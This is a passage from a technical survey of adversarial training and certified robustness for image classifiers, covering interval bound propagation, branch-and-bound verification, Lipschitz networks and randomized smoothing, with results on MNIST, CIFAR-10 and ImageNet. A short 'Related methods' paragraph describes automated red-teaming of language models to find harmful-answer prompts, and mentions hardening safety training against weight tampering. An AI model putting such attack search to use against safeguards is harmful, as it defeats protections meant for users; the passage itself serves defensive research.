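A trainer could use the gradient-free attack on only some of the batches. With 5,000 queries on one batch in 20 and 100 PGD steps on the others, training takes about 1.8 times as much compute as with PGD alone. The network would then be trained on far fewer of the perturbations that get past the thresholds, and it is unknown whether these would be enough.

Another option is to train briefly on gradient-free attacks at the end. One pass over MNIST with 5,000 queries per image takes 300 million forward passes, about 1.7 times the compute of the ten PGD passes in the earlier example. Brief fine-tuning has worked well with gradient-based attacks on several norms, but a network that has already learned the thresholds may need more than one pass to unlearn them.

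A trainer can also compute perturbations in advance. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* adds images perturbed to fool other, fixed networks. A trainer could likewise run a gradient-free attack on a fixed network once per image, which would again take 300 million forward passes on MNIST, and reuse the results in every epoch. These perturbations do not adapt as the weights change, so the new network may learn to resist them but remain vulnerable to others.

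Rao and colleagues' patches suggest a fourth option, which is to use queries only for the part of the search where gradients fail. On MNIST, that part is choosing which black pixels to push past 0.3. Once a pixel crosses that threshold, PGD can adjust the perturbation. A short search for promising pixels followed by gradient steps could take far fewer than 5,000 queries and would also raise the loss above that of a point near the boundary.

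### Related methods

Developers of language models also combine gradient-free search with gradient-based training. Words are discrete, so an attacker cannot change a prompt by arbitrarily small amounts, as they can with pixel values. Instead, a person or a program, often another language model, proposes prompts and keeps those that produce a harmful answer. The trainer then updates the weights by backpropagation so that the model answers these prompts safely. The same limits apply, since the model learns little from a weak search and may learn to handle only the style of prompt that the search tends to produce. Prompts also have no equivalent of an ℓp ball, so it is harder to say which attacks the training should cover.

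Some defences are called gradient-free or "zeroth-order" because they avoid gradients in the outer step rather than the inner one. Verma, Subramanyam and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser*, protect a closed model, which can be queried but whose weights are hidden. They place a denoising network in front of it. Since they cannot backpropagate through the closed model, they use queries to estimate how to update the denoiser. The training noise is random rather than chosen by an attack, so the method does not address gradient masking in the inner step.

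*Aligned but Fragile* (2026) also estimates weight updates without backpropagation, by slightly changing a language model's weights and measuring the effect. The goal is to make the model's safety training harder to undo by tampering with its weights or internal activations. *Inexact Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth and Nonconvex Stochastic Composite Optimization and Applications* (2025) studies gradient-free optimisation of functions that contain a maximum, and lists training robust neural networks as an application.

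## Why certified accuracy lies below accuracy under attack

Certified defences, the other alternative that Tramèr and Boneh named, replace the search for a harmful perturbation with a proof that none exists. Gradient masking does not affect such a proof, because it covers every perturbation in the set and not just those that an attack finds. According to the third claim, certified defences prove much less robustness than adversarial training appears to reach. Even with a single perturbation set, this gap can arise because a verifier fails to prove that a robust network is robust, or because a network trained to make proofs succeed resists fewer attacks.

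### Interval bound propagation

For each incorrect label, the margin is the correct label's score minus that label's score. To certify an image, a verifier computes a lower bound on each margin over the whole perturbation set. If every bound is positive, no allowed perturbation can change the predicted label.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the cheapest way to get such a bound. It starts with an interval for each pixel, which for an ℓ∞ ball runs from x − ε to x + ε, and computes an interval for every neuron, layer by layer. Melis and colleagues write each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. A layer with weights W and constants b changes them as follows:

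new centre = W · μ + b

new radius = |W| · r

Here |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so IBP applies it to both ends of the interval. The calculation takes two matrix products per layer, about twice the work of classifying the image once.

The true output always lies inside the final interval, but the interval can be far too wide. A tiny network with one input shows why:

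f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x + 1) + 0.5

The two ReLU neurons cancel, so the output is always 0.5. Suppose that a positive output means class A, and that x can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. IBP then proceeds as follows:

1. The input has centre 0 and radius 1.
2. Each neuron receives x + 1, with centre 1 and radius 1. This is the interval [0, 2], which the ReLU leaves unchanged.
3. The output has centre 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, which gives the interval [−1.5, 2.5].

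The lower end is negative, so IBP certifies nothing, although no input can change the class. An output of −1.5 would require the first neuron to be 0 and the second to be 2 for the same x. IBP allows this because it keeps only an interval for each neuron and does not track how both depend on x.

The error can grow with every layer. Suppose the absolute weights of each neuron add up to 3. Over seven layers, an input radius of 8/255 can grow by a factor of 3⁷ = 2,187, to about 69. In the real network, positive and negative weights may cancel most of this growth, but the intervals do not reflect that.

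### Linear relaxations and branch-and-bound

A linear relaxation bounds each neuron by linear functions of the input instead of two fixed numbers. In the tiny network, x + 1 is never negative for x between −1 and 1, so both neurons equal x + 1 exactly. The verifier can then subtract one from the other, get 0.5, and certify class A.

Trouble starts when the number z that enters a ReLU can be either negative or positive, which makes the neuron "unstable". Its output then bends at zero, and no single line describes it. If z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the verifier can enclose the bend between two lines:

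α · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u · (z − l) / (u − l), with any α from 0 to 1

Now let x in the tiny network range from −2 to 1, so that z = x + 1 ranges from −1 to 2. IBP still gives a lower bound of −1.5 on the output. The lines give −0.5 with α = 1 and about −0.17 with α = 2/3, the best choice of α. That bound is much tighter than IBP's, but it still isn't positive.

Branch-and-bound finishes the proof by splitting the problem at the bend. If z is at least 0, both neurons equal z, and if z is negative, both equal 0. The output is 0.5 in each case, so two easy proofs cover the whole range. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these ideas by searching for good slopes α, splitting unstable neurons where the lines are too loose, and using a second set of adjustable numbers, β, to account for the splits. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, call it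 the state of the art, since it won the field's verification competition from 2021 to 2025.

Given enough time, branch-and-bound can settle whether the network is robust on any image, but each split can double the number of subproblems, so 30 unstable neurons may produce more than a billion. Researchers therefore set a time limit per image and count the image as uncertified if time runs out. As a result, certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), one CIFAR-10 network has a certified accuracy of 51.35% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 with fast bounds alone, and 63.24% with branch-and-bound. At 8/255, the certified accuracy of a network trained by the same method rises only from 34.64% to 35.44%.

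The extra proofs take a lot of computation. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, estimates that verifying one network on the CIFAR-10 test set at 2/255 takes about 30 hours on a single graphics processor. Training that network took about four and a half hours. Much of the verification time may be unnecessary for comparing methods. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds, the total time for one group of networks fell from 1,585 to 227 hours, and the same networks still performed best.

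### The verification gap

The verification gap, the difference between a network's accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy, is very large after ordinary adversarial training. PGD training lowers the loss at individual perturbed images but does nothing to keep the bounds over the region between them tight. De Palma trained a seven-layer convolutional network, CNN-7, on PGD attacks at 2/255. It kept 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, but branch-and-bound, given up to 600 seconds per image, certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. At 8/255, the figures were 41.62% and 0%.

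Networks of the same architecture that De Palma trained to be certifiable had a far smaller gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. At 2/255, accuracy was 70.71% under attack and 64.60% certified. At 8/255, the figures were 36.80% and 35.52%, so a better verifier could raise certified accuracy by at most 1.28 points.

A small radius makes robustness easier to prove, even after adversarial training. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, De Palma's PGD-trained network had 34.17% accuracy under attack at a radius of 1/255, and the verifier certified 17.4% of the first 500 images.

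Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) found a similar contrast for ℓ2 in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*. They used α,β-CROWN on 1,000 images per dataset to compare a PGD-trained network with one trained to be certifiable. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Trained on PGD attacks | Trained to be certifiable |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.0 | 74.3 | 94.5 |
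| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 23.3 | 71.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 10.2 | 56.6 |

These figures leave out accuracy under attack, so they do not measure the verification gap. The PGD-trained network is probably much more robust than 10.2% suggests. Croce and Hein's ResNet-18, trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, kept 59.8% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of radius 0.5. If the PGD-trained network here does about as well, roughly 50 points of its robustness are real but unproved.

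### What training for tight bounds costs

Certified training makes the bounds part of the loss. The trainer computes the loss as if every margin were at its lower bound, which can only overstate the damage that an attacker can do. PGD can only understate it:

loss at the PGD perturbation ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss from the interval bounds

Lowering the loss on the right makes the network robust and the proof easy, but it also restricts the weights, because training has to shrink their absolute values or switch neurons off for the entire perturbation set to keep the intervals from growing. It therefore penalises useful combinations of positive and negative weights along with harmful ones.

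Sometimes the network can avoid the penalty by computing the same function differently. The tiny network could set its output weights to zero and always return 0.5, and its interval would then be exact. For other functions, no choice of weights helps. Consider a network with one input and one hidden layer that outputs 1 at x = −1, 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, as the function |x| does. Each hidden neuron's contribution to the output either never falls or never rises as x grows. Let p(x) be the sum of the contributions that never fall, and q(x) the sum of all the others, including the constant. For x between −1 and 1, IBP takes the highest value of each part:

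upper bound = p(1) + q(−1)

The outputs at −1 and 1 add up to 2, so this bound equals 2 − [ p(−1) + q(1) ]. The sum in brackets is at most 0, because p(−1) ≤ p(0), q(1) ≤ q(0), and p(0) + q(0) = 0. The upper bound is therefore at least 2 for every such network, although |x| never exceeds 1 on this range. So IBP cannot prove even that the output stays below 1.5.

This proof covers only networks with one hidden layer. For networks in general, De Palma cites work showing that those trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions.

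The restriction also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, which robust accuracy cannot exceed. De Palma's certifiable network for 8/255 classified 55.13% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 78.16% for the PGD-trained one. At 2/255, the figures were 81.55% and 88.23%.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Jovanović and colleagues found in 2022 that training on relaxations tighter than intervals often makes the network worse, even though tighter relaxations should restrict it less. They call this the paradox of certified training. According to De Palma's summary, it occurs because interval bounds change more smoothly and continuously with the weights, which makes them easier to optimise.

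A tighter bound can jump when the lower line around an unstable ReLU switches slope. A common rule sets this slope, α, to 1 if u is larger than |l|, and to 0 otherwise. Suppose l is −1 and a small weight update raises u from 0.99 to 1.01. The slope switches from 0 to 1, and the lower line's minimum drops from 0 to −1, while the neuron's true minimum stays at 0. The gradient just before the switch does not reflect this jump. Such an update moves the ends of an IBP interval only slightly.

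Kaulen and colleagues' results suggest that the paradox depends on the radius. They tuned plain IBP and CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the inner layers and a linear relaxation for the final bound. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP reached 60.94% certified accuracy and IBP reached 55.99%. Among the networks they list for 8/255, the highest certified accuracy was 35.35% for IBP and 34.41% for CROWN-IBP. CROWN-IBP can also be set to shift from linear bounds to plain intervals during training, and at 8/255 it worked well only when the weight on the linear bounds had fallen almost to zero by the end.

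### Small boxes around an attack

SABR, a method that Müller and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps the intervals but applies them to a smaller region. For an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε and a chosen fraction λ between 0 and 1, it works as follows:

1. Run PGD inside a smaller ball of radius (1 − λ) · ε to find a harmful image x′.
2. Draw a box of radius λ · ε around x′, which fits inside the original ball.
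3. Propagate this box through the network with IBP and train on the resulting loss.

With λ = 1, this is plain IBP training, and it approaches adversarial training as λ approaches 0. De Palma used λ = 0.7 at 8/255. The centre of the box therefore lies up to 2.4/255 from the original image, and the box extends 5.6/255 in each direction. At 2/255, λ was only 0.01.

A small box gives narrow intervals, so it restricts the weights less, and PGD places it where the network is likely to fail. Because the box does not cover the whole ball, a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust throughout the ball. Robustness has to be proved after training, usually by branch-and-bound.

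MTL-IBP, a related method, computes the PGD loss and the full IBP loss separately and adds them with weights:

loss = (1 − w) · PGD loss + w · IBP loss

De Palma set w to 0.004 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. In Kaulen and colleagues' experiments at 2/255, two such mixtures, SABR and MTL-IBP, reached 64.44% and 64.54% certified accuracy, more than eight points above plain IBP. At 8/255, both had only a slight advantage over IBP, and only among networks tuned for high certified accuracy.

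Jiang and colleagues also used a version of SABR to train ℓ2 networks to be certifiable, but with λ = 0.00001, which makes the loss almost the same as in adversarial training. These networks' large advantage over PGD-trained ones may therefore come in large part from other parts of the training, such as special initial weights and an early penalty that keeps the intervals narrow.

### CIFAR-10 in 2026

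The table lists the strongest certified results for ℓ∞ alongside results for networks trained on attacks. Accuracy under attack is accuracy against AutoAttack, and an asterisk marks certified accuracies computed on the first 500 test images.

| Radius | Network | Under attack (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CNN-7 trained on PGD (De Palma) | 73.26 | 1.2* |
| 2/255 | CNN-7 trained to be certifiable (De Palma) | 70.71 | 64.60 |
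| 2/255 | Certifiable network of Melis and colleagues | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 trained on attacks (Croce and Hein) | 65.6 | not reported |
| 8/255 | CNN-7 trained on PGD (De Palma) | 41.62 | 0.0* |
| 8/255 | CNN-7 trained to be certifiable (De Palma) | 36.80 | 35.52 |
| 8/255 | SortNet | not reported | 40.39 |

SortNet's architecture limits how fast its outputs can change. De Palma notes that extra generated training images improve SortNet's result further, and he suspects that ordinary ReLU networks are fundamentally limited at this radius.

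The training gap between the best network trained on attacks and the best certifiable one depends heavily on network size. Between De Palma's two CNN-7 networks, it is 2.55 points at 2/255 and 4.82 points at 8/255. But Croce and Hein's much larger WideResNet-70-16, trained with extra images, beats the certifiable CNN-7 by 28.8 points at 8/255. That result is several years old, so the best accuracy under attack is probably higher now. At this radius, the training gap is a much larger problem than the CNN-7's verification gap of 1.28 points.

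Certified training has so far gained less from other architectures. De Palma's ResNet-18 at 2/255 classified 74.01% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 81.55% for the CNN-7. Kaulen and colleagues got very good results from a wider CNN-7, but other sizes, including the standard one, were also among the best for some methods.

The third claim fails for ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST. At a radius of 0.3, Kaulen and colleagues certified 94.00% accuracy for a network trained with plain IBP, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues keeps at most 88.13% under attack. The certified network therefore provably resists attacks on more images than the older one. Adversarial training may have improved since, but on this task a network no longer has to be less robust to be certifiable.

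### Learning from a robust teacher

De Palma's certifiable networks in the table owe part of their accuracy to networks that are almost impossible to certify. He first trains a "teacher" on PGD attacks. A "student" with the same architecture then trains on a mixture of attack and interval losses, plus a term that pulls the values in its last hidden layer towards the teacher's:

loss = certified training loss + β · squared distance from the teacher's values

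The β here is a fixed weight, unrelated to the β in α,β-CROWN. The distance accounts for the student's interval bounds, so the student must stay close to the teacher over a range of perturbations as well as at the attacked image.

Over six training runs at 2/255, the teacher raised average certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43% and accuracy on unaltered images from 79.83% to 81.59%. At 8/255, unaltered accuracy rose by about a point, but certified accuracy hardly changed. The teacher has to be robust, since teachers trained only on unaltered images gave worse results. On TinyImageNet, a ResNet-18 teacher's student had lower certified accuracy than a CNN-7 teacher's student (26.09% compared with 27.40%), even though the ResNet-18 teacher was more accurate and more robust.

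### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Most papers on certified training report one network per method, although every method can trade accuracy on unaltered images for certified accuracy. So a new method may look better only because its developers chose a different balance or tuned it more carefully. Kaulen and colleagues instead ran 300 training trials for each method on each benchmark. They kept each network unless another trained with the same method beat it on both measures.

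At 2/255, newer methods show real progress over plain IBP. SABR did best when accuracy on unaltered images mattered more, and one of its networks reached 81.96% accuracy on unaltered images and 64.11% certified accuracy. MTL-IBP had the highest certified accuracy by a small margin. At 8/255, all the methods performed about equally well, and plain IBP, from 2018, was among the best when accuracy on unaltered images mattered more. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress with interval-based training has stalled at larger radii.

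Even these results are somewhat too high, because the settings were tuned on the test images. This is common in the field, and De Palma tuned his networks the same way. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings on a separate fifth of the training images, every method did worse at 2/255. If they also left those images out of training, the smaller training set may explain part of the drop.

### Variation between random seeds

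Le and Cao trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their random seed, which determines, among other things, the initial weights and the order of the training images. All had about 99.5% accuracy on unaltered images, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007, α,β-CROWN certified 54.3% of 100 test images on average, but the standard deviation between networks was 28.9 points.

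Le and Cao compare this variation with the gains in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reports confidence intervals. The largest gain is 9.85 points, so they consider such results unconvincing. But they trained their own ten networks in the ordinary way, which does nothing to control the bounds. They also count only successful proofs, so much of the variation may come from differences in how easy the networks are to verify rather than how robust they are.

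Certified training gives much steadier results. Kaulen and colleagues repeated training with three seeds and found a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points. De Palma's six runs gave 95% confidence intervals of ±0.24 points at 2/255 and ±0.50 at 8/255. By that standard, SortNet's lead of almost five points at 8/255 is real, but the top certified accuracies at 2/255 (64.54% to 65.08%) are too close to rank the methods.

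## Why most certificates fit one shape of perturbation set

Interval bounds start from a range for each pixel, so they suit the ℓ∞ ball, which is a box. Other ways of proving robustness also fit one shape of perturbation set much better than the rest.

### Dual norms

Suppose a classifier with two classes computes the score w · x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel value, and returns class A if the score is positive. A perturbation r changes the score by w · r. Over an ℓp ball of radius ε, the largest possible change is

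largest change = ε · ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Against a linear classifier, an ℓ1 attacker does best by putting the whole perturbation on the pixel with the largest absolute weight, so the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞. An ℓ∞ attacker does best by moving every pixel by ε in the harmful direction, which changes the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual.

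The table compares two linear classifiers for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. It gives the largest change in each classifier's score at the usual radii, ignoring the limits on pixel values.

| Weights | ℓ∞, radius 8/255 | ℓ2, radius 0.5 | ℓ1, radius 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 of size 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| One of size 0.554, the rest zero | 0.017 | 0.28 | 6.65 |

The classifier with many small weights and the one with a single large weight are equally robust in ℓ2, so an ℓ2 certificate does not distinguish between them. On an image with a score of 0.5, however, the first can fail under an ℓ∞ attack and the second under an ℓ1 attack.

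A linear classifier can have an exact certificate for each ball because all three norms of w are easy to compute. For a deep network, a method usually has to track one norm through all the layers. It can then guarantee robustness in another norm only within a ball of that norm that fits inside the certified ball.

### What the conversion loses

A certificate for a ball also covers every ball inside it. An ℓ∞ ball in d dimensions is a cube whose corners are √d times as far from its centre as its faces are, so the largest ℓ∞ ball inside an ℓ2 ball of radius R has radius R/√d. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55.4. The table shows what a certificate at each of the usual radii guarantees for the other norms.

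| Certified ball | Guaranteed ℓ∞ radius | Guaranteed ℓ2 radius | Guaranteed ℓ1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, radius 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| ℓ2, radius 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ1, radius 12 | 1/255 | 0.22 | 12 |

A verifier that handles only boxes could enclose the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 in a box. The box must extend 0.5 along every coordinate, so its corners lie at an ℓ2 distance of 27.7 from the image. An attacker who can change every pixel value by up to 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. A classifier gives that grey image only one label, so the verifier could certify images from at most one class.

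### Networks with a Lipschitz bound

A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the distance between two inputs. For a network with two classes whose score f(x) is positive for one and negative for the other, this gives a certificate directly:

certified radius = |f(x)| / K

With more than two classes, the verifier computes a radius for the predicted class against each other class and takes the smallest. The proof is deterministic and needs only one evaluation of the network.

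A tight K is hard to find. Multiplying the layers' constants always gives a valid bound, but often a very loose one, because the factors compound from layer to layer as they do with intervals. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid this in *LipNeXt* by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector and leave its ℓ2 length unchanged. Each such layer has a constant of exactly 1, so the product of their constants is also 1.

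This solution works only for ℓ2. A rotation by 45 degrees can turn the change (1, 1) into (1.41, 0), which keeps the ℓ2 length the same but raises the largest value from 1 to 1.41. With 3,072 values, an orthogonal matrix can turn a change of 8/255 in every value into a change of 1.74 in a single value. Matrices that preserve every ℓ∞ length can only reorder the values and flip their signs, which leaves a network almost nothing to learn. SortNet, a network built for ℓ∞ certificates, therefore uses a different kind of layer.

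The ℓ2 requirement also restricts how a network can combine neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image's edges preserves ℓ2 distances only if its filter has one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Apart from a possible sign change, such a filter only shifts the image. LipNeXt therefore has no ordinary convolutions. It shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, up, down, left or right, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. An ordinary gradient step would make these matrices non-orthogonal, so training updates them by small rotations and corrects the accumulated rounding error once per pass.

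On CIFAR-10, a LipNeXt network with 512 million parameters, trained with extra generated images, classified 92.7% of unaltered images correctly. Its certified accuracy was 81.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (0.14), 68.6% at 72/255 (0.28) and 55.8% at 108/255 (0.42). A certificate at the largest of these radii also covers an ℓ∞ radius of just under 2/255, where networks certified directly for ℓ∞ reach about 65% certified accuracy.

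On ImageNet, networks with two billion parameters reached 41.2% at a radius of 0.14 and 22.4% at a radius of 1. At the larger radius, the best earlier Lipschitz network that Hu and colleagues list reached 14.2%. At the smaller radius, an earlier network trained with generated images had already reached 40.7%, so the improvement there is slight.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no special architecture. It takes any base classifier f, adds random noise to many copies of the image, and returns the label that f gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for Gaussian noise. If every pixel value receives independent noise with standard deviation σ, f returns the most common label with probability pA, and no other label has a probability above pB, then the smoothed classifier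 keeps its label within the ℓ2 radius

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because a normally distributed number is less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean 90% of the time. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1:

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

On CIFAR-10, this guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.64 / 55.4 = 0.0116, or about 3/255.

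Among all base classifiers with the observed probabilities, the one that a given perturbation would harm most is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation. A perturbation of ℓ2 length D moves the cloud of noisy images D/σ standard deviations towards that boundary. With two classes, the probability of the right label falls to Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − D/σ ), which stays above one half when D is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(pA). The direction of the perturbation does not matter because the Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction.

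This argument also shows that the certified set cannot be larger than the ℓ2 ball. For every perturbation longer than R, some base classifier has the same probabilities but changes its label under that perturbation. A larger certificate therefore requires different noise or more information about f.

In practice, a program has to estimate pA by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label and another 100,000 to compute a lower bound on its probability, then set pB to 1 − pA. The program abstained if the bound was one half or less. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls this slowness the method's main weakness.

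Smoothing did well on ImageNet in ℓ2, the norm it suits. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of 500 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 37% at a radius of 1, where LipNeXt reached 22.4% seven years later. But a 224 × 224 ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.66/255, less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

More noise allows larger certified radii but destroys image detail. To certify an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, smoothing needs an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. With σ = 0.5, the base classifier would have to give the right label on 99.975% of the noisy copies. With σ = 1, about 96% would be enough, but in one comparison a network smoothed with that much noise classified only 45.9% of unaltered images correctly.

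### The ℓ∞ radius shrinks with dimension

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would give similar guarantees for other norms. Three papers from 2020 showed, each under different conditions, that noise can give only very limited guarantees for ℓ∞.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider noise that is independent and identically distributed in every pixel, symmetric around zero and continuous. For pA of at least one half, they prove that the certified ℓp radius is at most

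σ / ( 2√2 · d^(1/2 − 1/p) ) · ( 1/√(1 − pA) + 1/√pB )

For ℓ∞, the power of d becomes √d. In the example above, no noise of this kind with the same standard deviation can certify a radius of more than about 5.1/255, compared with 3/255 for Gaussian noise.

The proof uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of all pixel values. An ℓ∞ attacker who raises every pixel by ε raises the sum by d · ε. The noise in different pixels partly cancels, so it changes the sum with a standard deviation of only √d · σ. The attack therefore overwhelms the noise once ε is somewhat larger than σ/√d, whatever the exact shape of the noise.

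In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) allow the noise to be dependent across pixels but require the guarantee to hold for every base classifier. For a fixed ℓ∞ radius, the noise variance must then grow in proportion to the input dimension d in at least 99% of the pixels. They conclude that certifying an ℓ2 radius with Gaussian smoothing and dividing it by √d is close to the best smoothing method for ℓ∞.

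The broadest result, from Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, is that smoothing methods whose certificates use only the label probabilities cannot reach useful certified accuracy in high dimensions at an ℓ∞ radius above the order of 1/√d. This holds for any noise, including noise that changes with the image. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) suggests double sampling, which gathers extra information about the base classifier, as a possible way round this limit.

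With Gaussian noise, the bound in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) does not imply the same problem for ℓ2. The bound contains a factor of 5/√d, but this multiplies a typical length of the noise, which grows as √d, so the two cancel. In the CIFAR-10 example, the bound allows an ℓ2 radius of about 2.5, well above the 0.64 that smoothing certifies.

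None of these limits rules out small ℓ∞ radii on small images. Blum and colleagues certified 62.6% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 by dividing an ℓ2 radius by √d, only about 2.5 points below the best network certified directly for ℓ∞ in 2026. When they enlarged the images to 64 × 64 pixels and doubled the noise, certified accuracy hardly changed. Neighbouring pixels in an enlarged image repeat each other, which probably helps the network classify it despite the noise. A photograph taken at high resolution has less of this repetition.

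### Uniform noise for ℓ1

For ℓ1, a different noise gives larger radii. Yang and colleagues add noise to each pixel value that is equally likely to be anywhere between −λ and λ. The noisy copies then fill a box around the image, and a perturbation moves the box. If one pixel changes by t, a share t/(2λ) of the old box lies outside the new one. Changes to several pixels together move at most the sum of their shares outside. The probability of the right label, ρ, can therefore fall by at most ‖r‖₁/(2λ), which gives

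certified ℓ1 radius = 2λ · (ρ − 1/2)

At probability ρ = 0.9, uniform noise with λ = 0.866 (standard deviation 0.5) gives an ℓ1 radius of 0.69, while Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gives 0.64. The larger advantage of uniform noise is that the base classifier tolerates much more of it.

Uniform noise gives almost no protection against changes to all the pixels at once. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image rises by 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step, the noise boxes around the original and changed images share only 17% of their volume. Kumar and colleagues prove that uniform noise can certify an ℓ2 radius of at most 2λ/√d, which is 0.03 in this example, and an ℓ∞ radius of at most 2λ/d.

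Yang and colleagues compared uniform noise with Laplace noise, the earlier choice for ℓ1. On CIFAR-10, uniform noise raised certified accuracy from 39% to 59% at an ℓ1 radius of 1, and from 3% to 18% at a radius of 4. Better training and pre-training on other images raised the 18% to 33%. A radius of 4 is still only a third of the 12 that researchers commonly use when they train against ℓ1 attacks.

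### Combining the certificates

Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, smooth one base classifier twice, once with Gaussian and once with uniform noise, and combine the results as follows:

1. If both versions return the same label, the combined classifier returns it too. For each norm, it reports the larger of the two certified radii.
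2. If one version abstains, the combined classifier uses the label and radii of the other.
3. If the two labels differ, or both versions abstain, the combined classifier abstains.

The base classifier trains on the sum of Gaussian and uniform noise. A penalty keeps its outputs under this combined noise close to its outputs under each type of noise alone.

The table gives average certified radii on the CIFAR-10 test set, with misclassified images counted as zero. Consistency training penalises a network whose predictions vary between noisy copies of an image. For methods that use only Gaussian noise, the ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii are equal.

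| Accuracy on unaltered images | Gaussian, ℓ1 and ℓ2 | Gaussian with consistency training, ℓ1 and ℓ2 | Combined, ℓ1 | Combined, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 45% | 0.492 | 0.762 | 0.823 | 0.769 |
| about 60% | 0.527 | 0.734 | 0.783 | 0.742 |
| about 71% | 0.503 | 0.648 | 0.666 | 0.637 |
| about 74% | 0.455 | 0.545 | 0.577 | 0.556 |

Uniform noise gives a larger average ℓ1 radius than Gaussian noise when the two are compared at equal accuracy. With a standard deviation of 0.25 for both, the average radius was 0.430 for Gaussian noise and 0.331 for uniform noise, but accuracy on unaltered images was ten percentage points higher with uniform noise. When Nandi and colleagues increased the uniform noise until accuracy was about 75%, its average radius rose to 0.967.

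Most of the combined classifier's ℓ2 robustness comes from Gaussian noise. With the base classifier from the 60% row, Gaussian smoothing alone gave an average of 0.742 in both norms. Adding uniform smoothing raised the ℓ1 average to 0.783 and left the ℓ2 average unchanged.

This gain covers few new attacks. For an image with exactly these two average radii, a perturbation inside the ℓ1 ball of radius 0.783 but outside the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.742 has to change a single pixel value by more than 0.70. The ℓ2 ball already contains nearly all of the ℓ1 ball. The average ℓ2 radius also guarantees robustness only up to about 3.4/255 in ℓ∞, and the method has no separate ℓ∞ certificate.

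### Whether the certificates concern one classifier

Each kind of noise defines a different smoothed classifier, even if the base network is the same. An ℓ1 certificate for the version smoothed with uniform noise does not apply to the version smoothed with Gaussian noise, so a developer who deploys only the Gaussian version cannot claim that ℓ1 radius.

Nandi and colleagues combine both, but taking the larger of the two radii weakens the guarantee. Suppose both versions return "cat", with an ℓ1 radius of 1.0 for uniform noise and 0.6 for Gaussian noise. A perturbation of ℓ1 size 0.8 leaves the uniform version at "cat" but may change the Gaussian version to "dog". The combined classifier then abstains, so the attacker has prevented the correct label without producing a wrong one.

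Near the edge of the larger radius, the combined classifier can even return a wrong label. The probability of "cat" under uniform noise may be so close to one half there that the program abstains because of sampling error. The combined classifier would then return "dog" under the second rule.

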